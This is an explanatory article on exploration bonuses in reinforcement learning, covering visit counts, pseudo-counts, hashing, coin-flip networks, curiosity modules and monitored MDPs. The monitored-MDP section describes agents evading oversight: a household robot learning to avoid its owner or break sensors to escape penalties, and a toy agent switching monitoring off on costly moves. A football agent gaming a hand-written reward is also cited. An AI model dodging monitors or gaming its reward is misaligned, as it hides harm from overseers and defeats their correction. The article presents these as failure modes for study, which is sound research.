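# Exploration bonuses in reinforcement learning, and why they cannot replace rewards the agent never observes

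## Rare rewards, unobservable rewards and exploration bonuses

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent learns a task by trial and error. Each action changes the agent's surroundings and is scored by a number called the reward. In many tasks the reward is zero almost everywhere, and an agent that tries actions at random may never find the few that produce a positive reward. Designers therefore often add an exploration bonus, an extra reward that the agent computes from its own experience and that is typically higher in situations it has seldom met or cannot yet predict. These bonuses were devised for tasks in which the agent sees every reward. They help much less in tasks where every action is scored but the agent sees only some of the scores, or none.

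### How an agent learns from rewards

The standard model of such a task is the Markov decision process (MDP). At each step the agent observes a state s and takes an action a, and the environment returns a reward r and a new state s′. "Markov" means that the reward and the new state depend only on the current state and action. At first the agent does not know how either is determined, and it has to learn from what it observes.

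Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, uses a column of five cells as an example. The agent can move up or down from each of the three middle cells, s₁, s₂ and s₃. An episode, meaning one attempt at the task, ends when the agent enters the top or bottom cell. Entering the bottom cell earns a reward of 1, and every other move earns 0.

A policy is the rule by which the agent chooses actions, for instance "always move down". The return is the sum of rewards over time, with each later reward shrunk by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1:

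return = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

With γ = 0.9, an agent that starts in s₁ and moves down three times collects 0 + 0 + 0.81 × 1 = 0.81. From s₂, going straight down is worth 0.9, while going up first and then coming back is worth 0.9³, or about 0.73, so the shorter route has the higher value. At γ = 1, moving up from s₂ and moving down from s₂ are worth the same, because the agent can reach the goal either way, and the values don't show which move is better. At γ = 0, only the last step before the goal has any value.

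These numbers are Q-values. The Q-value of a state and an action, Q(s, a), is the expected return from taking that action and following a given policy afterwards. Q-learning, one of the basic algorithms of the field, keeps a table of estimated Q-values for the best policy and corrects one entry after each step:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

Here α is the learning rate, and the maximum is over the actions a′ available in the new state. The term in brackets is the difference between the old estimate and a new one equal to the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best next action.

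Suppose the table starts at zero and α = 1. In the first episode the agent wanders until it steps from s₃ into the goal, which changes only Q(s₃, down), to 1. In the second episode a move from s₂ down to s₃ gives 0 + 0.9 × 1, so Q(s₂, down) becomes 0.9. A third pass brings Q(s₁, down) to 0.81. Value spreads backwards from the reward, one cell per pass. Until the agent first enters the goal, however, every update computes 0 + 0.9 × 0 and the table stays at zero.

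So the agent also needs a way to try different actions. The usual method is ε-greedy exploration. The agent takes a random action with a small probability ε and otherwise takes the action with the highest Q-value. This is plenty of exploration for a column of five cells.

### Why rare rewards defeat random exploration

A reward is sparse when the agent always observes it but it is zero for almost all states and actions. Suppose a task consists of n two-way choices and only one sequence is rewarded. A random agent finds that sequence with probability 2⁻ⁿ per attempt, so it needs 2ⁿ attempts on average. Ten choices take about a thousand attempts, twenty about a million and thirty about a billion. *Efficient exploration with Double Uncertain Value Networks* (2017) makes the same calculation for a chain of N states with a single reward at the far end, where the chance per episode is 2 to the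 power −(N − 1). Until its first success, the agent sees only zero rewards, so its chance of success doesn't improve from one episode to the next.

A slightly richer example shows how much better an agent can do. *Deep Exploration via Randomized Value Functions* (Osband, Van Roy and colleagues, 2017) describes a diver who starts in the top left corner of an N × N grid and sinks one row per step, moving left or right. A chest in the bottom right corner holds either a treasure worth 1 or a bomb worth −1, with equal odds, and the diver can open it only by going right at every step. Each move right gives a reward of −0.01/N. The diver does not know in advance which of two buttons means "right" in each cell.

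An agent that maximises expected reward never goes near the chest, since the chest's expected content is worth 0 and the trip reduces its reward. Random perturbations get it there about once in 2ᴺ episodes, which for N = 50 is roughly 10¹⁵, a quadrillion (the paper prints "quintillion"). An agent that explores only for what it will learn on the next step also fails, because once it knows the buttons in the first cell, moving right there again teaches it nothing immediate. An optimistic agent succeeds because it treats the unopened chest as a treasure until it observes otherwise. It goes right wherever it knows the button and guesses where it does not, so each episode shows it the correct button in at least one more cell on the diagonal, and it reaches the chest within N episodes. Osband and colleagues call this deep exploration: the agent accepts several steps that teach it nothing or reduce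 its reward for the sake of what it can learn at the end of them.

The standard hard case for practical systems is *Montezuma's Revenge*, a game for the Atari 2600 console. The player guides a figure through a labyrinth of ladders, ropes, traps and monsters. Each of the three levels has 24 rooms arranged as a pyramid, according to *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation* (2016). The player earns points for things such as picking up keys and jewels or getting through the exit of a room, but the chances to do so are far apart. The first points come from a key in the opening room. To reach it, according to *Exploration in Feature Space for Reinforcement Learning* (2017), the figure must go down a ladder, cross by way of a pole to a raised platform, go down a second ladder, move left and jump over an enemy, and climb a third ladder. The player must then go back with the key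 and open one of two doors.

*Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* (Lintunen and Machado, 2026) puts the route to the key at about 70 individual decisions. If each were a coin flip between a right move and a fatal one, random play would succeed about once in 10²¹ attempts. This is only an illustration, because many sequences of moves reach the key. But the agent picks from 18 actions every four frames (*Playing Atari Games with Deep Reinforcement Learning and Human Checkpoint Replay*, 2016), and most mistakes near the enemy end the attempt.

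Early results are consistent with this arithmetic. The deep Q-network (DQN) is Q-learning with a neural network in place of the table. With ε-greedy exploration, it scored 0 in *Montezuma's Revenge* after 200 million frames, more than five weeks of continuous play. In 2016, an agent with an exploration bonus saw 15 rooms in 50 million frames, while the same kind of agent without one saw two. The game is still hard a decade later. Lintunen and Machado compared four agents on ten hard Atari games at 200 million frames each. Their own agent, which learns reusable multi-step skills, did best in *Montezuma's Revenge*, but none of the four beat the human reference score there within that limit.

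### What an exploration bonus adds

A designer can address sparse rewards by writing extra rewards by hand, such as one for getting closer to the key, but this takes expert knowledge. Aubret, Matignon and Hassas (2019), in *A survey on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning*, point out that rewarding progress in a navigation task requires knowing the shortest path, and whoever can compute that has already solved the task. Hand-written rewards can also teach the wrong behavior. Murphy describes a football-playing agent that earns a reward for touching the ball and learns to touch it repeatedly instead of trying to win.

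An exploration bonus needs less knowledge of the task. The agent computes it from its own history, and the learning algorithm works with the sum:

total reward = environment reward + β × bonus

The environment reward is the task's numerical score for an action. The weight β sets how much the exploration bonus counts relative to that reward. The sum of the environment reward and the weighted bonus replaces r in the Q-learning update, and the rest of the algorithm can stay the same.

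A simple bonus for a small task is 1/√N(s), where N(s) is the number of visits to state s so far. The bonus is 1 on the first visit and 0.1 on the hundredth. In the long chain, this makes failed episodes useful. The bonus soon shrinks for states near the start but stays high for those at the edge of the explored region, and Q-learning carries the higher values back towards the start, as it did with the value of the goal in the five-cell column. The agent therefore heads for the edge and extends the explored region.

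Parisi, Mohammedalamen and colleagues (2024), in *Monitored Markov Decision Processes*, name three families of bonus:

- bonuses for rarely visited states, of which the visit count is the plainest;
- bonuses for hard-to-predict states, where the agent trains a model of its surroundings and earns a reward when the model's prediction is wrong;
- bonuses for impactful actions, which pay for changing something in the environment.

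The broader term for this approach is intrinsic motivation, which comes from psychology. Aubret and colleagues illustrate it with a student who does his mathematics homework because he finds it interesting, while an extrinsically motivated classmate does it for the grade. In reinforcement learning, the environment reward corresponds to the grade.

The idea goes back to work on artificial curiosity around 1990. According to the chronology in Schmidhuber (2010), the earliest version gave the agent an intrinsic reward proportional to the prediction errors of its own model of the world. *Curious Model-Building Control Systems* (Schmidhuber, 1991) explains why this should produce exploration. The agent seeks out situations that its model predicts badly, and as the model learns from them, the errors and the reward shrink until the agent gets "bored" and moves on. The paper also points out that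 where the environment is random, the errors never shrink, so the agent keeps going back to noise from which it can learn nothing. Schmidhuber instead rewarded improvement in the model's reliability. He added this curiosity term to any external reward and trained the agent on the sum with Q-learning, which is the formula above with β = 1. In a test world of 100 states, part random and part predictable, the model's error fell up to ten times faster than under random search.

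### Rewards the agent does not see

In the problems discussed so far, the agent observes every reward, but most rewards are zero. Parisi and colleagues consider what happens when the agent cannot observe every reward. Their example is a household robot whose owner and home sensors give it positive feedback for clean dishes and negative feedback for water on the floor. But the owner is sometimes out, and the sensors do not cover every room and may break. If the robot spills water and neither the owner nor a sensor detects it, the robot receives no feedback, even though the spill is just as bad.

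In sparse-reward problems, an agent that observes a reward of zero learns that its action earned nothing. The robot in the empty house observes no number at all, which the literature writes as ⊥, for an unobservable reward. The actual reward may be a penalty of 10, a gain of 2 or zero, and it still counts towards the return. The robot can wrongly treat the missing rewards as a sign that all behaviour is equally good. Worse, it can learn that avoiding the owner or breaking the sensors is a good way to avoid penalties.

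Parisi and colleagues object to keeping the ordinary MDP and treating the feedback as delayed until the owner comes home, finds the floor wet and complains. They argue that the agent would then have to trace the complaint back through a long series of actions. The complaint may also never come, because the water may dry before the owner returns or the robot may spill only where the owner will not look.

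The situation also differs from the better-known problem of partial observability, in which the agent cannot fully observe the state, like a robot in a maze that cannot tell where it is. The household robot can tell where it is and what it has just done, but it cannot observe the reward. *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)* (2025) makes the same distinction. A task can have both problems at once.

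### The monitored MDP

Parisi and colleagues formalise this by splitting the problem into two processes. The environment is an ordinary MDP that rewards every action. The monitor is a second process, with states and actions of its own, that decides what the agent gets to see of those rewards. Together they form a monitored MDP, written as the tuple

⟨Sᵉ, Aᵉ, Pᵉ, Rᵉ, M, Sᵐ, Aᵐ, Pᵐ, Rᵐ, γ⟩

with e for environment and m for monitor.

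| Component | Environment | Monitor |
|---|---|---|
| States (S) | where the robot is, whether the floor is wet | whether the owner is home, which sensors are on |
| Actions (A) | wash a dish, carry a glass | ask for feedback, or do not ask |
| Transitions (P) | depend on the environment's state and action | depend on the states and actions of both |
| Rewards (R) | rᵉ, the score for the chore | rᵐ, for example a cost for using a sensor |

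The monitor function M takes the true environment reward rᵉ and the monitor's state and action at each step, and outputs a proxy reward r̂ᵉ, which is either a number or ⊥. The agent observes the environment state, the monitor state, the monitor reward rᵐ and the proxy r̂ᵉ. Its goal is to maximise the discounted sum of rᵉ + rᵐ, in which rᵉ counts even when the agent does not observe it.

In some tasks the agent has to ask for feedback through what it does in the environment, such as pressing a button, fetching a device or walking into a room with a working camera, rather than through a separate action. A request can also fail. The definition covers all these cases because the monitor's next state also depends on the environment.

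The monitor affects what the agent observes but not rᵉ. An agent built on this assumption can therefore apply what it learned about spilled water while the owner was watching to the hours when the owner is away. A best policy also always exists, because M does not appear in the sum that the agent has to maximise. But the agent may be unable to find that policy from what it observes, as a very small example shows.

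### Three states and a wrong zero

Parisi and colleagues place an agent among three states, A, B and C, with B in the middle. Moving from B to A gives a reward of −10, and moving back gives 2. Moving from B to C gives −1, and moving back gives 1. With every move the agent may ask for monitoring without penalty. It sees the true reward if it asks and ⊥ otherwise. The best policy goes back and forth between B and C, for a net reward of 0 per round trip.

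Suppose the agent treats ⊥ as zero, as if this were an ordinary sparse-reward task. It can then replace any penalty with zero by not asking to see the reward on the penalized move, and still collect the gain by asking on the way back.

| Round trip | True rewards | True total | Total with ⊥ read as zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| B to A to B | −10, +2 | −8 | 0 + 2 = 2 |
| B to C to B | −1, +1 | 0 | 0 + 1 = 1 |

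The agent settles on the loop through A. It estimates that it gains 2 per round trip, but it actually loses 8. Discounting does not correct this error. With γ = 0.9 and starting in B, the agent estimates the value of looping through A forever at about 9.5. The true value is about −43, compared with −0.5 for the loop through C.

Too little exploration does not cause the error. With only three states, the agent may well have moved to A with monitoring on and recorded the −10. But the Q-table has separate entries for "move to A and ask" and "move to A and do not ask". The second keeps receiving zeros, so the maximum in the update selects it, and more experience only reinforces this wrong value. A bonus for rare states would send the agent to A, B and C a few more times without correcting the false zero, a limitation that applies well beyond this example. Learning an estimate of the environment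 reward that does not depend on whether monitoring was on fixes the error here.

Even if the agent asks every time, it can fail in this example if the monitor distorts the rewards. Suppose the monitor clips all rewards to the range from −1 to 1, a common practice in reinforcement learning. The −10 then appears as −1 and the +2 as +1. Both round trips appear to break even, so the agent has no reason to prefer the right one.

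Before choosing a bonus, a practitioner should ask whether the agent always, sometimes or never observes the environment reward. If it always does and the rewards are mostly zero, the problem is exploration, which bonuses are designed to address. If it sometimes does, the agent has to go where it can observe rewards and apply what it learns there to the places where it cannot. If it never does, *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)* calls the problem "hopeless", because no amount of experience could identify the best policy. The practitioner should ask this about each part of a task separately, because the answers can differ. For example, the household robot may get feedback on the dishes every evening but never on how it waters the plants. For such cases, *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (2025) replaces the usual notion of a best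 policy with one that allows for rewards the agent will never observe.

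## Bonuses for rarely visited states

The number of times an agent has tried an action is a rough measure of how much it knows about that action. After two tries, the average reward it has seen may be far from the true average, and after a thousand it is usually close. A count-based bonus is therefore larger for actions the agent has tried less often. Researchers have proved that such a bonus leads to almost the best possible behaviour in small tasks. In large tasks such as video games, the agent hardly ever meets exactly the same state twice, so it needs a substitute for the count.

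### How observed rewards correct optimism

Optimism means treating untried actions as good until observed rewards show otherwise. The diver in the grid reached the chest because of it. A choice between two buttons shows how rewards correct this optimism. Button A always gives a reward of 0.5 and button B always gives 0.2, but the agent doesn't know this at first. It scores each button by adding 1/√N to the button's average reward so far, where N is the number of times it has pressed that button, and it presses the button with the higher score.

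Suppose the agent has pressed A 100 times, so that A scores 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.6. After one press, B scores 0.2 + 1 = 1.2, so the agent keeps pressing B. B's score falls to 0.7 after four presses and to 0.58 after seven, and the agent goes back to A. If B's reward had been 0.9, its score would have stayed above 0.6 and the agent would have kept pressing B, the better button. The bonus makes the agent try B, and the rewards it then observes determine whether it stays. Optimism therefore fails when the agent does not observe those rewards.

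### A count bonus with a guarantee

Strehl and Littman (2008), in *An analysis of model-based Interval Estimation for Markov Decision Processes*, extended this rule from single choices to whole tasks. Their algorithm, MBIE-EB (model-based interval estimation with exploration bonus), keeps three records for every state s and action a: the number of tries N(s, a), the average observed reward R̂(s, a), and the fraction of tries T̂(s′ | s, a) that led to each next state s′. It then solves for Q-values that satisfy

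Q(s, a) = R̂(s, a) + γ Σ T̂(s′ | s, a) max Q(s′, a′) + β/√N(s, a)

where the sum is over next states s′ and the maximum over actions a′. The first two terms give the value of the action according to the agent's observations so far, and the last term is the exploration bonus. As in the long chain, the bonus also raises the value of earlier actions that lead towards little-tried ones. For an action that the agent has never tried, the algorithm starts from a Q-value of 1/(1 − γ), the largest possible return when no reward exceeds 1.

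The bonus uses a square root because the average of N random rewards typically differs from the true mean by an amount proportional to 1/√N, so halving the error takes four times as many tries. The table shows this bonus for β = 1, next to a bonus of β/(1 + N), which shrinks faster.

| Visits N | β/√N | β/(1 + N) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| 25 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.01 |

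The guarantee for MBIE-EB starts from a tolerance ε and a failure probability δ, both of which the designer picks. With probability at least 1 − δ, the agent's policy comes within ε of the best possible expected return from its current state on all but a limited number of steps. For |S| states and |A| actions, and leaving out constants and logarithms, that limit is

|S|²|A| / (ε³(1 − γ)⁶)

The proof relies on optimistic value estimates. If β is large enough, the computed Q-values very probably never fall below the true ones. An agent that follows the policy with the highest computed value then either achieves nearly that value or has a good chance of taking an action it has tried too few times to judge. Each time it takes such an action, a count rises, so this can happen only a limited number of times.

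Strehl and Littman assume finite sets of states and actions and rewards between 0 and 1. They also assume that the agent always knows its state and sees every reward, a condition that a later variant, Monitored MBIE-EB, relaxes. The bound limits how many poor steps the agent takes but not when it takes them, so an agent may act well for a long time and then start making mistakes again when it reaches an unfamiliar part of the task.

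The bound is also far too loose to predict training time. For 100 states, four actions, γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, the formula gives 4 × 10¹³ steps. The theory would require a β of roughly 40 in a task whose largest reward is 1. Designers take the form of the bonus from the theory and choose β by trial and error.

### A bonus that shrinks faster

In *Near-Bayesian Exploration in Polynomial Time*, Kolter and Ng (2009) argued that MBIE-EB explores more than is practical for most agents. They proposed the bonus β/(1 + N) for an agent that starts with beliefs about the effects of its actions and updates them as it observes the results. They also changed the standard of success, comparing this agent with an ideal one that maximises its expected reward over the next H steps given the same beliefs. The ideal agent may leave an action unexplored if what it would learn is unlikely to increase its reward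 within H steps. By this standard, the number of poor steps is at most of the order |S||A|H⁶/ε², again ignoring logarithmic factors, so it grows in proportion to the number of states rather than to its square.

If the bonus shrinks too fast, the agent may never find the best policy. Kolter and Ng proved that a bonus that shrinks as 1/N^p, with p greater than 1/2, lacks the guarantee that MBIE-EB has. Their counterexample has two buttons. One gives a reward of 1 with probability 3/4 and 0 otherwise, and the other gives a known, fixed reward slightly below 3/4. After many presses, the first button's average can still be too low by chance, by an amount of the order of 1/√N, and by then the bonus is too small to make up for it. With a probability of more than 0.15, the agent switches to the fixed button. It then never returns, because the first button's count and average no longer change.

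The greedier bonus, β/(1 + N), shrinks faster but can still earn more reward in practice. It did so when Kolter and Ng tested both bonuses on a chain of five states in which each action had the opposite effect 20% of the time, using the best β for each (2.5 in both cases). The β from their theorem, 72 in this task, was much too large. They stress that the test is tiny. The β/√N bonus is safer for long runs in which settling for a second-best option would lose a lot of reward, and β/(1 + N) suits short runs in which a near-best option is good enough.

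### Why exact counts fail on images

Both algorithms keep a table with one row for each state and action. An Atari frame has 210 × 160 pixels, each with 128 possible values. If a car in the background moves by one pixel, the frame is a new state with a count of zero. Nearly every frame is therefore new and earns the same bonus, which gives the agent no guidance on where to go. The agent needs a measure of familiarity based on how many similar frames it has seen.

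### Pseudo-counts from a density model

*Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation*, by Marc Bellemare and colleagues at Google DeepMind, derives such a measure from a density model, which assigns a probability to each possible state based on the states seen so far. The model can give a reasonable probability to a new frame if it resembles earlier ones.

Let ρ be the model's probability for a state x, and ρ′ its probability for x after training on x once more. If the model simply tracked frequencies, ρ would be the count of x divided by the total count, and one more sighting would add 1 to both. Bellemare and colleagues require the same of any density model. They write N̂ for the unknown pseudo-count and n̂ for the unknown total:

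ρ = N̂ / n̂  and  ρ′ = (N̂ + 1) / (n̂ + 1)

The first equation gives N̂ = ρn̂. Putting this into the second gives ρ′(n̂ + 1) = ρn̂ + 1, and therefore

n̂ = (1 − ρ′) / (ρ′ − ρ)  and  N̂ = ρ(1 − ρ′) / (ρ′ − ρ)

The pseudo-count depends on how much another observation of x changes the probability the model assigns to it. Suppose ρ is 0.02. If another observation raises the probability to 0.03, the pseudo-count is 0.02 × 0.97 / 0.01, or about 2. If it raises the probability only to 0.0201, the pseudo-count is about 196. The formula requires that observing a state never lower its probability. If the probability does not change, the pseudo-count is infinite and the bonus is zero.

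Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett (2026), in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?*, use a case small enough to check by hand. There are only four possible observations, labelled 0 to 3. The model adds one to the count of each label, so that none starts with probability zero. After t observations, N of them of a given label, the model's probability for that label is

ρ = (N + 1) / (t + 4)

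and after one more sighting it is

ρ′ = (N + 2) / (t + 5)

This gives 1 − ρ′ = (t + 3 − N) / (t + 5) and ρ′ − ρ = (t + 3 − N) / ((t + 4)(t + 5)). Dividing the first by the second gives n̂ = t + 4, and multiplying that by ρ gives the pseudo-count N̂ = N + 1, which is the real count plus the 1 that the model added at the start. For a label seen twice in six observations, ρ is 3/10, ρ′ is 4/11 and the pseudo-count is 3.

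Pseudo-counts match real counts less closely on images. Bellemare and colleagues tested them in *Freeway*, a game in which a chicken crosses a busy road. They alternated long periods in which the chicken waited with long periods in which it walked up, and tracked the pseudo-count for reaching the top of the screen. It was close to zero at the first crossing and then grew roughly in line with the real count, even though the cars were in different places each time. The pseudo-counts were only a fraction of the real counts, but they were lower for the rare event than for the common one.

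The derivation also connects counting with curiosity by showing that a suitable density model gains at most 1/N̂ of information from one sighting of a state. A bonus equal to that gain shrinks at least as fast as 1/N̂, so in small tasks Kolter and Ng's result applies, and an agent using the bonus explores too little for the MBIE-EB guarantee. This is an argument for a bonus of 1/√N̂ instead.

### The result on Montezuma's Revenge

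In their Atari experiments, Bellemare and colleagues used the bonus 0.05/√(N̂ + 0.01), where N̂ is the state's pseudo-count. The 0.01 limits the bonus for a new state to 0.5, about ten times the bonus for a state with a pseudo-count of 1. A simple density model predicted each pixel of a shrunken grey image from some of the others. The agent learned with a version of DQN that mixed the usual targets with the returns the agent had collected.

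This agent reached 15 rooms of *Montezuma's Revenge* within 50 million frames, compared with two without the bonus. By 100 million frames, one of its five runs consistently scored 6,600 points, the highest score any learning agent had reached in the game as of 2016. The original DQN had scored zero after twice as much training.

The result also depended on the learning algorithm. Bellemare and colleagues added the same bonus to A3C, which discards its experience after each update instead of storing it for reuse. With the bonus, the number of games in which A3C failed to do clearly better than random play fell from 15 to 10, out of 60. But in *Montezuma's Revenge* this agent averaged only 142 points, against 3,439 for the DQN version, according to a comparison in *#Exploration* (Tang, Houthooft and colleagues, 2016). Tang and colleagues suggest that an agent which rarely finds a reward has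 to learn from the same success many times. A count bonus should therefore help less when the algorithm discards its data.

### Counting with hash codes

This method's density model is awkward to train. *Count-Based Exploration with Neural Density Models* (2017) replaced the simple pixel model with a neural network, but the theory still requires the model to learn more slowly over time. The model must also train exactly once on each visited state, which rules out the usual practice of training on batches of stored data.

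Tang and colleagues avoid the density model by sorting states into groups and counting the groups. Their simplest method, SimHash, turns a state into a list of numbers g(s) and multiplies it by a fixed matrix A of random numbers with k rows. It keeps only the signs:

code(s) = sign(A g(s))

Each row of A cuts the state space in two, and the code records which side of each of the k cuts the state is on. States that point in similar directions tend to get the same code. The bonus is β/√N, where N is the number of times the agent has visited a state with that code. A larger k divides the states into finer groups.

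The hash bonus works well when the state is a short list of meaningful numbers. In four simulated control tasks with sparse rewards, such as driving a car out of a valley, the learning algorithm reached the goal in all four with the bonus and in none without it. When the state is an image, the result depends on what is hashed. After 50 million steps of *Montezuma's Revenge*, the agent that hashed raw pixels scored 0. It scored 238 when Tang and colleagues instead divided the screen into cells and hashed the average colours in each cell. But in *Frostbite*, hashing raw pixels raised the score from 2,869 to 4,683, and hashing codes from a trained network raised it to 5,214.

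MBIE-EB raises the value of an untried action before the agent takes it, whereas an agent with a hash bonus has to reach a new state and collect the bonus before it can learn from it. The agent with a hash bonus therefore still depends on some random exploration at the start.

### Counts from the successor representation

*Count-Based Exploration with the Successor Representation* (Machado, Bellemare and Bowling, 2018) derives a visit count from the successor representation, which an agent can also learn for other purposes. The successor representation of a state s has one entry for each state s′, which is the expected number of visits to s′ when the agent starts from s and follows its policy, with later visits discounted by γ. The agent is in exactly one state at each step, so the entries add up to 1 + γ + γ² + …, or 1/(1 − γ), for every state s.

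The agent learns these entries step by step, starting from zero, so during learning the sum for a rarely visited state stays well below its final value. Machado and colleagues therefore give the agent a bonus of 1 divided by the sum. With γ = 0.95 and a learning rate of 0.1, the first visit typically brings the sum to about 0.1 and the bonus to 10. After many visits, the sum approaches 20 and the bonus approaches 0.05.

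Machado and colleagues tested the bonus in RiverSwim, a six-state task with a small reward that is easy to reach and a much larger one that is hard to reach. Over 5,000 steps, a standard algorithm collected a total reward of about 25,000 without the bonus and about 1.2 million with it. The theoretical support is weaker. They prove that a slightly altered version of the sum lies within bounds that depend on the visit count, but the gap between the bounds is γ²/(1 − γ), which is about 18 for γ = 0.95. For such values of γ, the theorem gives a reason to expect the sum to behave like a count but does not prove that it does.

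The agent for Atari games used learned features in place of states. The table gives average scores after 100 million frames for this agent, a similar network without a bonus, and two agents with pseudo-counts.

| Game | No bonus | Successor representation | Pseudo-count, simple model | Pseudo-count, neural model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Montezuma's Revenge* | 0 | 1,395 | 2,942 | 1,672 |
| *Venture* | 1,220 | 1,349 | 0 | 856 |
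| *Gravitar* | 1,078 | 457 | 200 | 275 |
| *Private Eye* | 113 | 104 | 33 | 14,386 |

No counting method scores highest in every game, and in *Gravitar* the agent without a bonus did best. Scores also vary a lot between runs. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the successor-representation agent ended with between 400 and 2,500 points. It also depended heavily on its features, and its average in that game fell to 100 without the extra training task of predicting the next frame.

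### Coin-flip networks

*Flipping Coins to Estimate Pseudocounts for Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (Lobel, Bagaria and Konidaris, 2023) estimates visit counts with an ordinary neural network and no density model. Each time the agent visits a state, it flips a fair coin and labels the visit +1 or −1. The average of a state's labels tends towards zero as visits accumulate, so its distance from zero can be used to estimate the number of visits.

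After one visit the average is +1 or −1, and its square is 1. After two visits the four equally likely averages are 1, 0, 0 and −1, and their squares have a mean of 1/2. In general, with labels x₁ to x_N,

(average)² = (x₁ + x₂ + … + x_N)² / N²

Multiplying out the bracket gives N squares, such as x₁², each equal to 1, and products of two different labels, such as x₁x₂. Since the flips are independent, each of these products is as likely to be −1 as +1 and is zero on average. The expected value is therefore N/N², or 1/N.

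Lobel and colleagues train a network to predict the labels from the state, with squared error as the loss, so the agent does not have to store an average for each state. The network cannot predict individual random labels, so it minimises the error by predicting their average for each state. A single coin gives a very noisy estimate of 1/N (after two visits, its average is zero half the time). The agent therefore flips d coins per visit, and the network predicts all d averages. The mean of their squares estimates 1/N, and its square root is the bonus 1/√N. The network generalises by giving similar states similar predictions.

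An untrained pseudo-count network tends to output values near zero for an unfamiliar state, which would imply a very high count. Lobel and colleagues correct this by adding the output of a second, fixed random network, scaled so that a new state starts with a pseudo-count of about 1. They also train more often on states that seem rare, because common states would otherwise dominate the training data.

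Lobel and colleagues checked the counts on images of a 42 × 42 grid, where they could also count the true visits. After 100,000 steps, the coin-flip network's bonuses were close to the correct values, while the neural density model gave the same bonus to states visited once and states visited 25 times. They also compared the coin-flip network with random network distillation, a popular bonus that uses prediction error. The coin-flip network did better in six of nine tasks with a simulated robot arm, and tied in one. It also did better in four of five tasks with a simulated walking robot or robot hand.

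In the standard version of *Montezuma's Revenge*, however, all the bonuses Lobel and colleagues compared performed about equally well, so more accurate counts did not produce a higher score. The advantage over random network distillation appeared when they made the game more random by raising the chance that it repeats the previous action instead of taking the one the agent chose.

### When to use counts, and how they fail

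Counts suit tasks in which actions have partly random results and the agent observes its rewards. If the states fit in a table, an exact count with a bonus of β/√N is the simplest choice and has the best theoretical support. For a robot with a few dozen sensor values, hashing takes little compute and is easy to inspect. For images, coin-flip networks are the most convenient of the methods described here, although they need a large store of past states. Lobel and colleagues found that a larger store improved results slightly. All of these methods count visits over all of training, but some methods for tasks that change between episodes count visits within each episode.

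Coin-flip networks have also allowed counting where density models were impractical. *Online Preference Alignment for Language Models via Count-based Exploration* (2025) uses one to estimate how often a language model has produced similar answers to similar prompts during training.

The most common failure is a poor choice of features. If they are too fine, as with the raw pixels of *Montezuma's Revenge*, almost every state looks new. If they are too coarse, the agent gets no bonus for important changes. For example, a code that ignores a key is the same whether or not the key is in the room. A designer can test for both problems before training by checking how often codes repeat and whether they change when something important happens. *A Survey of Exploration Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes another approach, in which the density model works on features of the state instead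 of the state itself.

Even a bonus based on exact visit counts can reward meaningless variation. Viteri and colleagues give the example of a machine with an alarm that may or may not ring one day. At the start, the agent chooses permanently between inspecting the machine and playing with its display. Inspection reveals whether the alarm will ever ring but leaves the display off. The display responds to button presses with partly random digits and colours, but it follows a known rule, so the agent has nothing to learn from it.

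The agent receives the bonus 1/√(N + 1) for the four labels of the earlier example. After an inspection, nearly every observation is a 0, so the bonus for that label shrinks quickly. An agent that plays keeps seeing all four labels. Over 1,000 observations, inspection earns a total bonus of about 63, while pressing the two play buttons equally often earns about 111. Viteri and colleagues prove that over any period of at least 64 observations, every policy that maximises the total bonus skips the inspection. A better counting method would not help, because the counts are already correct. Leaving the display out of the counted features would remove the attraction, but the designer would have to know in advance that the display does not matter.

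## Bonuses for hard-to-predict states

A visit count shows how often an agent has been somewhere, but not whether it has anything left to learn there. A bonus for errors in the agent's own predictions, usually of the next state, is meant to measure this more directly. It works on images without a density model, and in 2018 an agent using such a bonus beat the average human score in *Montezuma's Revenge*. Its main weakness is still that it draws the agent to random events, as Schmidhuber pointed out in 1991.

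### Error or improvement

Bhaskara and Wang (2026), in *Curiosity-Critic*, write simple versions of Schmidhuber's two rewards, for the model's error and for its improvement, as formulas:

error bonus = ‖ŝ′ − s′‖

improvement bonus = ‖ŝ′ − s′‖ − ‖ŝ″ − s′‖

Here s′ is the next state the agent observed, ŝ′ is the model's prediction of it, and ŝ″ is its prediction for the same step after training once on that step. The bars stand for the distance between two lists of numbers.

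In a world without randomness, bonuses for prediction error and for improvement in prediction send the agent to similar places, because a large error usually means that the model can still improve. At random events, the error stays large even after the model stops improving, so improvement is the better measure of what the agent can learn. Improvement is harder to compute, since it compares two versions of a model that keeps changing. Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues (2017), in *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction*, knew of no computationally feasible way to measure it, so they used the error and tried to keep randomness out of what the model has to predict.

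### The Intrinsic Curiosity Module

Pathak and colleagues describe an agent watching leaves move in a breeze. No practical model can predict where every leaf will be in the image, so an agent given a bonus for errors in predicted pixels would keep earning it by watching the leaves, even though they don't affect the agent. Their method, the Intrinsic Curiosity Module (ICM), instead predicts a summary of the image. This summary should leave out the leaves but keep whatever the agent controls and whatever can affect the agent, such as a car driven by someone else.

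After each action a, which changes the image from s to s′, the module does the following:

1. An encoder network φ turns each image into a list of 288 numbers, its features. This gives φ(s) and φ(s′).
2. An inverse model takes both lists and predicts which action the agent took. The encoder learns together with this model, so it keeps the details that reveal the action.
3. A forward model takes φ(s) and the action, and predicts the features of the next image, φ̂(s′).
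4. The agent receives the bonus (η/2) ‖φ̂(s′) − φ(s′)‖², where η is a scale factor.

Suppose the agent turns left in a room with a flickering lamp. The walls shift across the image, which reveals the turn, so the encoder keeps their position. The lamp flickers in the same way whatever the agent does, so nothing trains the encoder to represent it. The bonus is small in a familiar room, where the forward model predicts the new position of the walls well, and large behind a door that the agent has never opened, where the prediction is poor.

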